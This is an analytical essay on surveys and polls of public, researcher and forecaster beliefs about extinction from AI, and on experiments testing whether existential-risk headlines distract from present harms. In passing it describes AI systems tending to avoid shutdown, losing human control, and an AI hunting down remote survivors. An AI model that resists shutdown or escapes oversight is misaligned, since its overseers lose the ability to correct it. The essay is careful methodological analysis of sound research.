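Most polls on AI and extinction don't ask for a number. YouGov has asked Americans to rate how likely and how concerning various causes of extinction are, and Rethink Priorities has asked them to choose the most likely cause. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked people to name causes without giving them a list, and compared the results with those of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that had done the same. Jain (2026) reports a more recent poll, for the magazine The Argument, in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.

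| What people had to do | Pollster and date | Sample | Answers about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the three likeliest causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without a list | Elsey and Moss, July–August 2024 | 1,452 British adults | 9% named it |
| Name the three likeliest causes by 2100, without a list | Existential Risk Observatory, by 2024 | Americans and Dutch people | 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named it |
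| Choose the likeliest cause from a list | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 4% chose it |
| Choose up to three causes from a list | YouGov, 2023, in Elsey and Moss | British adults | 17% chose it |
| Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 9% said at least moderately likely |
| Rate how likely AI is to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | 22% said at least moderately likely |
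| Rate how likely AI is to end the human race, with no deadline | YouGov, April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 44% said at least somewhat likely |
| Say how likely extinction from AI is | Jain, May–June 2026 | 3,008 US registered voters | 27% said likely |
| Rate concern that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% were at least somewhat concerned |
| Give a percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 912 college graduates | Median 2% |
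| Give a percentage chance of extinction from AI before 2100 | Rethink Priorities, June 2023, in Elsey and Moss | 2,407 US adults | Median about 15% |

In April 2023, a journalist could have reported that 4%, 9%, 22%, 44% or 46% of Americans feared extinction from AI. These figures don't contradict each other. One person might think nuclear war is the most likely cause of extinction, but also think AI is somewhat likely to end humanity in a few centuries and be concerned about this. That person would count towards the 44% and the 46% but not the other three.

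The deadline accounts for some of the range. When the same respondents used the same scale, more than twice as many rated extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 50 years as within 10. YouGov's 44% is higher still, but YouGov set no deadline and offered "somewhat likely" instead of "moderately likely", so it is unclear how much each difference mattered.

Asking people to choose one cause from a list also measures something different from asking them to rate each one. Anyone who picks nuclear war as the most likely cause can't also pick AI, but people can rate every cause as worrying. One in ten YouGov respondents was at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed, including an alien invasion.

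"Concerned" is a particularly ambiguous word. Rethink Priorities points out that people might use it to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. People can also think extinction is likely without saying they are concerned. YouGov found that 62% of Americans thought an "act of God" was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some of those who thought it likely but weren't concerned had religious reasons not to worry.

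Naming a specific cause seems to raise concern. When YouGov asked about the end of the human race before listing any causes, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. But 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, even though anyone worried about either has reason to worry about the end of the human race. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader one that includes it. In another YouGov survey, 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race, which includes AI.

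A list can also remind people of AI. In Britain, 17% chose AI from YouGov's list, but only 9% named it unprompted in Elsey and Moss's survey. The number of answers allowed doesn't explain this gap, since most people seem to have chosen only two causes from YouGov's list, while Elsey and Moss's respondents overwhelmingly named three. For climate change, more people named it unprompted (58%) than chose it from the list (38%). Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

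A little evidence suggests that embarrassment affects people's answers. Rethink Priorities also asked Americans to guess what percentage of others thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while only 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have hidden their own views, but they may also just have overestimated how worried others were.

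Some changes in wording matter less. In two YouGov polls in April 2023, 46% of respondents were concerned, although the later poll dropped earlier questions about superhuman AI and the "profound risks" in the pause letter. YouGov also randomly assigned people to three descriptions of the proposed six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when people read about the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when they also read the critics' objections. With only about 330 people per version, the poll could have missed a modest effect, but not one as large as the drop from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

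### When the format is the same

Two surveys can produce different estimates even when both ask for a percentage. The median estimate of extinction from AI this century was 2% in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey and about 15% in Rethink Priorities' poll. The institute surveyed graduates in 2022. Rethink Priorities surveyed a broader group of Americans in June 2023, days after the extinction statement, and also asked them about that statement. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates in the Rethink Priorities poll.

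Respondents were also split. The most common answer in the June poll was about 1%, so the 15% median falls between people who thought the risk was tiny and people who thought it was substantial. Not everyone regards 15% as high. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had told a *New York Times* podcast that one had to be an optimist about extinction from AI, and then put the chance at about 15%. Without the first remark, a listener might have taken that number as pessimistic.

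Self-selected audiences can give much higher figures. Before a public event on existential risk at Harvard, the median attendee put the chance at 40–60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But attendees picked from ranges instead of typing a number, and the question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

### Changes since 2023

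The safest way to see whether opinion has changed is to compare answers to the same question over time. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), the 2024 figure from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures from YouGov (2025). The ten-point fall by late 2024 is too large to be chance. The April 2023 polls may reflect a temporary peak, since they took place within weeks of the pause letter, when AI was unusually prominent in the news. The six-point rise in 2025 is less certain. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If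 the March poll's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 × √2, or 5.7 points, which is only slightly smaller than the rise itself.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, including in June 2026. Concern about extinction fell by ten points while general concern barely changed, which suggests that a poll on one is a poor guide to the other.

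By September 2026, concern about extinction had split along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A differently worded question shows a similar divide. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious". Some of the increase could fade, since a series of public warnings had come out that same week, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

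Wording, rather than a surge in concern, probably explains most of the gap between the 73% in the Quinnipiac University Poll that month and YouGov's 43% in June 2025. Even among liberals, YouGov found only 61% concerned, so moderates would have had to be far more worried than either liberals or conservatives for the national figure to reach 73%. Quinnipiac's respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, a weaker idea than AI ending the human race. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

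### Which claims about the public hold up

No single probability can represent what the public believes about extinction from AI. Surveys have produced medians of 2%, 15% and 1 in 30 million, and nobody has shown that one way of asking captures people's views best.

Whether a poll finds a majority can also depend on how the question is asked. Android Central (2025), citing an October 2025 YouGov poll, reported that most Americans thought AI would one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least a tenth of respondents must have thought both predictions likely. Those views are compatible, since people could use a less intelligent AI to do terrible things, but people who rate predictions one at a time may also call many of them likely without comparing them. Seven months later, only 27% of voters in The Argument's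 poll said extinction from AI was likely. Concern apparently rose over this period, so the difference is probably due more to the questions than to people changing their minds.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree with that without being terrified, so the title overstates the result. The title of Jain's article errs in the other direction by suggesting that voters don't care. A quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but didn't list AI among their two most important issues. A voter who ranked it third, behind prices and healthcare, would still care about it.

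It is safer to say that a sizeable minority takes the possibility seriously. Even when pollsters don't mention AI, 7% to 11% of people name it as a likely cause of extinction, and more than a quarter call extinction from AI likely when asked directly. It is also safe to say that people considered nuclear war a greater threat in 2023 and 2024, when it came far ahead of AI whether they named causes, chose them or rated them. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% of Americans still chose nuclear war in August 2025, although AI may have moved up since then.

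The difference between age groups also appears whether surveys ask about concern or likelihood. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities, which asked about likelihood, found that older people were less inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely. Yet the youngest adults were the most likely to disagree with the 2023 extinction statement, perhaps because many of them saw AI as one threat among several.

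## How AI researchers and forecasters answer questions about extinction

The figures that journalists quote from AI researchers and trained forecasters also depend on the exact question, even though researchers know the technology better than the public does and forecasters have more practice with probabilities. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 about researchers seeing a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research organisation.

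For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2,778 researchers who responded in October 2023 were 15% of those with working email addresses.

### Three wordings of the question

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the question, which differed in the cause or the deadline.

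| Cause and deadline in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The headlines left out disempowerment, but the question included it, so these are estimates of existential risk, not of extinction alone. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability respondents placed on literal extinction. She suspects the share may be low, partly because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments. A consistent respondent would not rate extinction as more likely than "extinction or disempowerment", so the median for extinction alone should be 5% or less.

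The mean is more than three times the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Suppose nine people answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 66%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 16.2%. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 66%, the mean would fall to 11% and the median would stay at 5%. The median is therefore the better figure for a journalist describing a typical researcher, but it doesn't show how many researchers are much more worried. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, gave a probability of at least 10%.

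The second row of the table is odd because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. Terrorists might also use it to design a virus, for example. The broader question should therefore have received higher answers, but it received lower ones. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, even though different people answered the two questions. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2, and the medians were also 5% and 10% when AI Impacts asked both questions in 2022.

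Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, as seems to have happened when YouGov asked the public about particular threats to the human race. Some respondents may also have misread the question. It asked about the inability to control AI "causing" extinction, which can sound like asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. The doubled median probably exaggerates the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

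The 100-year deadline made little difference, perhaps because most respondents thought any disaster would come within a century, or because they paid little attention to the deadline.

Almost all of the researchers also answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that it would exist, then divide 100% among possible outcomes. The median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. That category is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that such powerful AI exists should, if anything, raise the risk. The lower mean may therefore come from the response format, since respondents had to take probability away from good outcomes to give more to bad ones.

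On the same question, 68% of these researchers considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Catastrophe and extinction as separate questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had separate questions for extinction and lesser disasters. From June to October 2022, its 169 superforecasters and experts made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers about distant events.

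The forecasters gave one probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and another that it would cause extinction.

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Both groups clearly distinguished catastrophe from extinction. The experts' median for catastrophe was four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' was more than five times theirs. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a similar pattern for disasters from all causes, with the median superforecaster giving 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction. In their written reasons, several teams of forecasters argued that killing almost everyone would be far harder than killing a tenth of humanity, because an AI would have to hunt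 down people who lived in deserts, on small islands and in remote forests and posed no threat to it.

The superforecasters ranked AI and nuclear weapons differently for catastrophe than for extinction. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that extinction from AI was roughly ten times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons. If they had treated "catastrophe" and "extinction" as synonyms, they would have given the same ranking both times.

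The forecasts of nuclear deaths are less reassuring because nuclear experts and superforecasters gave similar probabilities to death tolls that differed by a factor of 80. Those figures came from separate exercises, whereas the tournament's forecasters could see the definitions of catastrophe and extinction together. Specialists may distinguish levels of harm better when they can compare them than when they see only one.

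The nuclear forecasts could also be close for a factual reason. A nuclear war that kills 10 million people might well escalate until it kills hundreds of millions, though survivors in remote places would still prevent extinction. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each expert about only one randomly assigned death toll, as Desvousges and colleagues asked each respondent about one number of bird deaths.

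Experts still disagree when the terms are defined precisely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up with 22 people who held opposing views. They forecast "existential catastrophe", which the organisers defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. As a check, the organisers also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% among the concerned participants and 1% among the sceptics. Both groups were asked about the same death toll, so most of that gap must come from different beliefs about AI and the world.

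### Did the survey lead its respondents?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, he objected that some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

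This is a fair criticism of the question about long-run effects, but the three questions about extinction or disempowerment contain no such assumption. Someone who thought machines would never reach that level could have answered 0%. The long-run question also produced the lowest mean, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results.

Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and the survey didn't require them to justify their estimates. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, partly because the extinction questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Grace replied that researchers' views on existential risk deserve at least one survey. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and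 inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

### Who chose to answer

People worried about AI could be overrepresented among the respondents, because 85% of the invited researchers did not reply. Some of AI Impacts' funding comes from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, and researchers who recognised AI Impacts' name might have guessed the subject. Margaret Mitchell, a critic of the pause letter, pointed out that AI Impacts had not invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics.

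AI Impacts tried to prevent self-selection by people worried about AI by describing the subject only as the future of AI progress and offering $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that worried specialists didn't produce the headline figure.

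Some kinds of bias remain possible, because even the respondents who had thought little about the subject had chosen to spend 15 minutes on a survey about AI's future. The known differences in response rates could bias the results in opposite directions. Women were less likely to take part and generally expected less extreme outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to take part, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

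Selection bias may be a bigger problem for the tournament. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could explain some of the difference between their forecasts, though people may also have joined the movement because they already thought the risk was high.

Another doubt is whether researchers who write "5%" mean something much smaller, since the public's estimates fell sharply when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for odds after showing examples of rare events. Grace thinks this is unlikely to have affected the median much. A researcher who believed the chance was one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The researchers who had thought most about the subject also gave numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers. She would expect lower numbers from them if reflection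 usually made people realise that they had meant a tiny risk. But nobody has tested AI researchers with the odds format.

### Are such probabilities any use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more fundamental objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, where they argue that governments should ignore these probabilities even if researchers collect them well. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify a probability.

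- The forecaster can use past cases, as an insurer uses records of car accidents. No past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- The forecaster can work from a reliable theory. Physicists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand impacts and have observed thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop.
- The forecaster can rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers", and they point out how widely these vary. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it so close to zero that the two answers differ by at least a factor of 100.

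A good record on other questions might show whose judgement to trust, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can't catch people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who predict events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that this forecaster never goes below 1%. The second forecaster is wrong about only one event in a hundred, and by a small amount each time. Under a standard scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the number of forecasts needed to tell them apart grows roughly as

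*N ≈ 1 / ε⁴*

where *ε* is the lowest probability that the second forecaster will give. With *ε* at 0.01, that is about 100 million forecasts each.

The calculation assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, which makes the comparison depend much more on luck. If they predicted the same events, as people in a tournament do, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the same rule. If the true probabilities were all below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Asking that many questions would be a lot of work but possible, so researchers could find out who exaggerates small risks. They still wouldn't know whether skill at predicting, for example, rare industrial accidents carries over to AI.

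The tournament's results support Narayanan and Kapoor on this point. The organisers scored the 38 questions whose answers had become known in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They found no correlation between accuracy on those questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results can't show whether the worried or the unworried participants' forecasts of extinction are more reliable.

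The same results also undermine their suggestion that anyone who does use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters underestimated AI more. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

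In a comment on the essay, one reader raises the strongest objection to its policy conclusions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why governments shouldn't also want policies that would work if it were high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in effect that a government has to justify limits on people's freedom with reasons the public can examine, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. Price put that burden on those who dismiss the danger, and more accurate forecasting wouldn't settle the disagreement.

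Grace makes a more modest case for asking researchers about extinction. She agrees that their guesses are unreliable evidence of what will happen, and thinks they should prompt closer study instead of being used as exact inputs to policy. But the survey does show what researchers think, and it disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

### Knowledge of safety research

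Experts may disagree partly because they have read different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About two thirds were academics and 9% worked on AI safety. Respondents rated their familiarity with several concepts, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown.

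The more familiar people were with that idea, the less they agreed that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (a correlation of −0.23). The pattern was similar for "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors). Of the people who knew that concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

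Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than rejection of it. The correlation is weak evidence for this, since familiarity accounts for only roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers (r² ≈ 0.05). People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. The sample included about ten safety researchers, nearly all of them presumably familiar with the concepts and worried about the risks, and they could explain much of the correlation. When Field had participants read a short passage, in some cases one arguing that advanced AI is dangerous, their views barely changed. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing a field, but the result does not support the idea that unfamiliarity causes the scepticism.

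The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. According to the results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

The survey also shows that general expressions of concern reveal little. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks a danger is real but exaggerated could consistently do so. But neither statement defined how large a catastrophe has to be, and some respondents may have had different events in mind each time.

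### Newer surveys

The tournament's forecasts are out of date as a guide to current expert opinion. They closed in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the low forecasts depended heavily on doubts that powerful AI would arrive soon. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded gave a median of 1% for extinction from AI by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070, compared with the 0.225% they had given without that condition.

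The AI Impacts figures are three years old and should be quoted with the date of the survey. The peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 but reports the surveys of 2022 and 2023, so readers could take its figures to be newer than they are. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and at the end of October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon".

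There are newer forecasts for catastrophe. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. Narayanan co-wrote it, which is consistent with his and Kapoor's preference for forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the same threshold as the tournament. The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) depend on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

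| Median expert's forecast of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the forecast for rapid progress is slightly below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave. The panel has different members, so this doesn't mean that experts have become less worried. The institute published no extinction forecast with these figures, so there is no equally recent replacement for the tournament's 3%.

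The panel also distinguished sharply between large and small disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while the public gave 35%.

Another survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), appears far more alarming. It asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, from discrimination to weapons. For 18 of these risks, the experts' average probability of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 was at least 10% if organisations took no further precautions. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or harm without a death toll, such as the collapse of democratic norms. A headline could therefore accurately say that experts see at least a 10%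 chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, while another, based on the panel's figures, could put the chance at no more than 1% even if AI advances rapidly.

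## What alarming headlines do to concern about present harms

The distraction hypothesis is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already causing. *Nature*'s editors raised this worry in their 2023 editorial, and many other critics of the open letters shared it. If they are right, a headline about the end of humanity has a downside even if the warning is true.

Psychologists have two rival theories about how a new fear affects older ones. One is that people have a "finite pool of worry", so anxiety about one threat leaves less for others. The other is that anxiety about one threat spills over and makes people more anxious about others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the evidence so far as mixed.

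The COVID-19 pandemic offered a natural test of whether a new threat reduces concern about an existing one. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites other research in which people worried less about the climate, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it during the pandemic.

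Spillover seems more likely with AI than in the pandemic, because extinction from AI and bias in AI involve the same technology, while a virus and the climate are separate problems. A frightening story about AI could easily make people more suspicious of AI in general.

### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis on 10,800 people. They recruited participants through Prolific, balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and allowed each person to take part only once.

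| | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 1 February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability |
| Study 2 | 21 May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood and impact |
| Study 3 | 13 June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Capability, likelihood and impact |

Each study had four groups. One read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. A second read five about immediate risks, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

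Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered 69 hypotheses, writing them down before collecting the data. This prevents researchers from choosing their hypotheses after seeing the results, but if none of the effects were real, about three or four of the 69 tests (69 × 0.05) would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They therefore reported adjusted p-values, which set a stricter standard, alongside the ordinary ones.

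### Why they split the first question

In Study 1, people rated how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem described. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure capability but later suspected that it mixed likelihood with impact. Someone might give a high rating because a problem seemed probable or because it would be very serious if it happened, so a higher average could mean either. The wording is also ambiguous because someone might think AI capable of helping to create a deadly virus but expect safeguards to prevent it.

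In Study 2, the researchers asked how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it occurred. The results left them unsure how far people distinguished the three ideas, so they included all three in Study 3.

The results of Study 3 also depended less on how people understood any one statement, because everyone rated all the statements. In the earlier studies, each person rated only one randomly chosen statement about existential risks and one about immediate risks.

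### What the headlines changed

The table shows how ratings from people who read about existential risks differed from the control group's. A positive number means a higher rating.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Difference | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
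| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

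The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Ratings of immediate risks also rose in six of the seven comparisons, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts that they would fall. Only the rise in Study 1 remained significant after adjustment, and that study used the ambiguous question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper, concludes that warnings about existential risk clearly increase concern about immediate risks, but the adjusted figures are too weak to support "clearly".

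The exception is the 0.42-point drop in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. The better reason to dismiss this drop is that more people answered the same question in Study 3, and the result was a slight rise. The margin of error for that rise, calculated from its p-value, is about 0.3 points either way, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The drop's adjusted p-value of 0.051 is a poor reason to dismiss it, because 0.049, just under the conventional cut-off of 0.05, would have been practically the same evidence.

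It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. The result in Study 2 may have been due to chance, or to having each person rate only one statement. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, so if the headlines distracted only British readers, an all-American study would have missed the effect. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if it were real.

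The paper's title says that these narratives "do not distract", but the results section says only that there is no consistent evidence that they do. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is similarly careful, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### Less likely but equally significant

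People in Study 3 rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones, and thought AI was less capable of causing them. Yet they rated the impact of both kinds of risk as roughly equal. Taken literally, these ratings mean a catastrophe for humanity would be about as significant as biased decisions or lost jobs.

That looks like extreme scope insensitivity, and it is more surprising than the bird experiment's result, where each person saw only one number, because these participants rated all the outcomes and could compare them. But they also gave AI's benefits about the same impact rating. This suggests that many people took "significant" to mean "important", which would apply to almost anything AI might do to a whole society, good or bad.

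The scale may also have hidden a difference, because someone who gives mass unemployment an 8 out of 10 has only two points left for the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi also use "existential" and "catastrophic" interchangeably, so the ratings don't isolate extinction. Asking people which outcome is worse, and how many times worse, would be more informative.

The likelihood ratings are also easy to overinterpret. Hoes and Gilardi write that people are "much more concerned" with immediate risks, but the commentary on their paper points out that people can see a risk as less likely without being less concerned about it. A person can worry more about a small chance of cancer than about a near-certain cold. The ratings cover only the next ten years, so someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 could truthfully rate it as very unlikely.

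### Limits of the headline experiments

Participants saw one set of five headlines, once. Months of coverage might wear people out or crowd out other stories in a way that five headlines can't. By late 2026, Americans had heard prominent extinction warnings for more than three years and still had everyday worries about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change. But nobody knows how afraid they would have been without the warnings.

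A newspaper has limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about biased hiring software. The experiments are a poor test of whether this replacement reduces concern about present harms, because the control group read nothing. Researchers would have to compare readers of existential headlines with readers of headlines about immediate risks. According to the commentary on the paper, its chart shows that existential headlines raised concern about immediate risks at least as much as headlines about those risks did. If so, replacing headlines about immediate risks with existential ones would do little to reduce that concern, at least in readers' immediate reactions.

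Ratings may also miss the distraction that matters most for policy, because a person can give every risk a 9 while a government has to decide which risks to address first. When Coleman and colleagues had people rank eight issues, extinction came only sixth. Hoes and Gilardi asked for rankings in their first two studies, and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

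Prolific's users are more familiar with surveys, and perhaps with AI, than most people. Rewriting the headlines with ChatGPT made the comparison fairer but may have made them tamer than those people see on social media. Being concerned is also different from taking action. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings centred on existential risk have not led to sustained public mobilisation.

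### Experiments with longer articles

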